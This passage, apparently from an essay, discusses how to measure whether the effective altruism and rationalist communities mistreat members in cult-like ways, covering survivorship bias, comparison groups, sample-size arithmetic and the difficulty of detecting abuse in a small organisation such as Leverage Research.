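The same community could therefore look almost harmless or thoroughly abusive, depending on whom the researchers asked. Effective altruism's own surveys resemble the second row, and Hassan's survey is closest to the last row.

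Among those who stayed, 14 per cent had worse mental health, but the share among all joiners could be higher because harmed members may have been more likely to leave. Suppose, with invented leaving rates, that 70 per cent of the people whose mental health got worse had left, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. About 25 per cent of all joiners would then have got worse. If both groups left at the same rate, the share would be 14 per cent. The estimates of how many people drop out aren't enough to work out the true share, because nobody has measured how much more likely harmed members are to leave.

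### A study that could tell the difference

A convincing study would start with lists of people who joined several years ago, such as everyone who attended a particular workshop, received a first grant or started work at one of several chosen organisations in 2020. Researchers would then contact everyone on the lists, including those who had left, much as Barker worked from a complete list of British Moonies.

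The study would also need to put the same questions to comparison groups of similar age and education, such as doctoral students and startup staff who began in the same year. The 2017 scale is the better choice because its items cover specific things that happened to the respondent. The researchers should add questions about what people knew before they joined, whether they could complain to anyone outside, and what they lost by leaving. They should also include former members of a group with well-documented abuse, to check that the questionnaire detects it. An outside university should hold the answers, since people who fear offending a funder may not trust researchers from within the movement.

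Before seeing any answers, the researchers would have to decide what counts as serious mistreatment. They might require, for example, that a respondent had experienced at least five of the listed behaviours "a lot" or "continually". Suppose 5 per cent of doctoral students pass that threshold and the researchers want to be able to detect a rate of 15 per cent among effective altruists. With the usual standards (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none), the number of people needed in each group is

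*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137.

About 140 people per group would therefore be enough, which is a modest number for movements of this size. The researchers would need about 430 per group to distinguish 5 per cent from 10 per cent. A study that reported separately on rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers would need about 140 people from each.

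The formula assumes that people's experiences are independent, but colleagues often share a bad manager. If the sample included ten people from each organisation, and their experiences were slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1), the required sample would rise from 140 to about 270. Low response rates would be a bigger problem, because the people who don't answer may be those who were hurt most or those who have forgotten what happened. The researchers could pay a random subset of non-respondents well to answer a few short questions, and see whether their answers differ from those of the people who responded.

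If effective altruists were no worse off than doctoral students, that would be good evidence against calling the movement as a whole a cult. It wouldn't mean that all was well, since some doctoral students are miserable. Much worse results for effective altruists would support the critics, and their survey answers would show whether the problem was isolation, control of information or something else.

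Even a well-run study of the broad communities could miss a single bad organisation. If the wider community had 5,000 people, a random sample of 140 would include, on average, one or two of Leverage Research's roughly 45 members, with a 28 per cent chance of including none. Saldaña and colleagues warn against using their scores to label a whole group as abusive or not, partly because experiences within a group vary widely. But they think many reports of continuous abuse from the same group would justify a legal investigation. For an organisation as small as Leverage, an outside investigator could interview everyone who had ever worked there.
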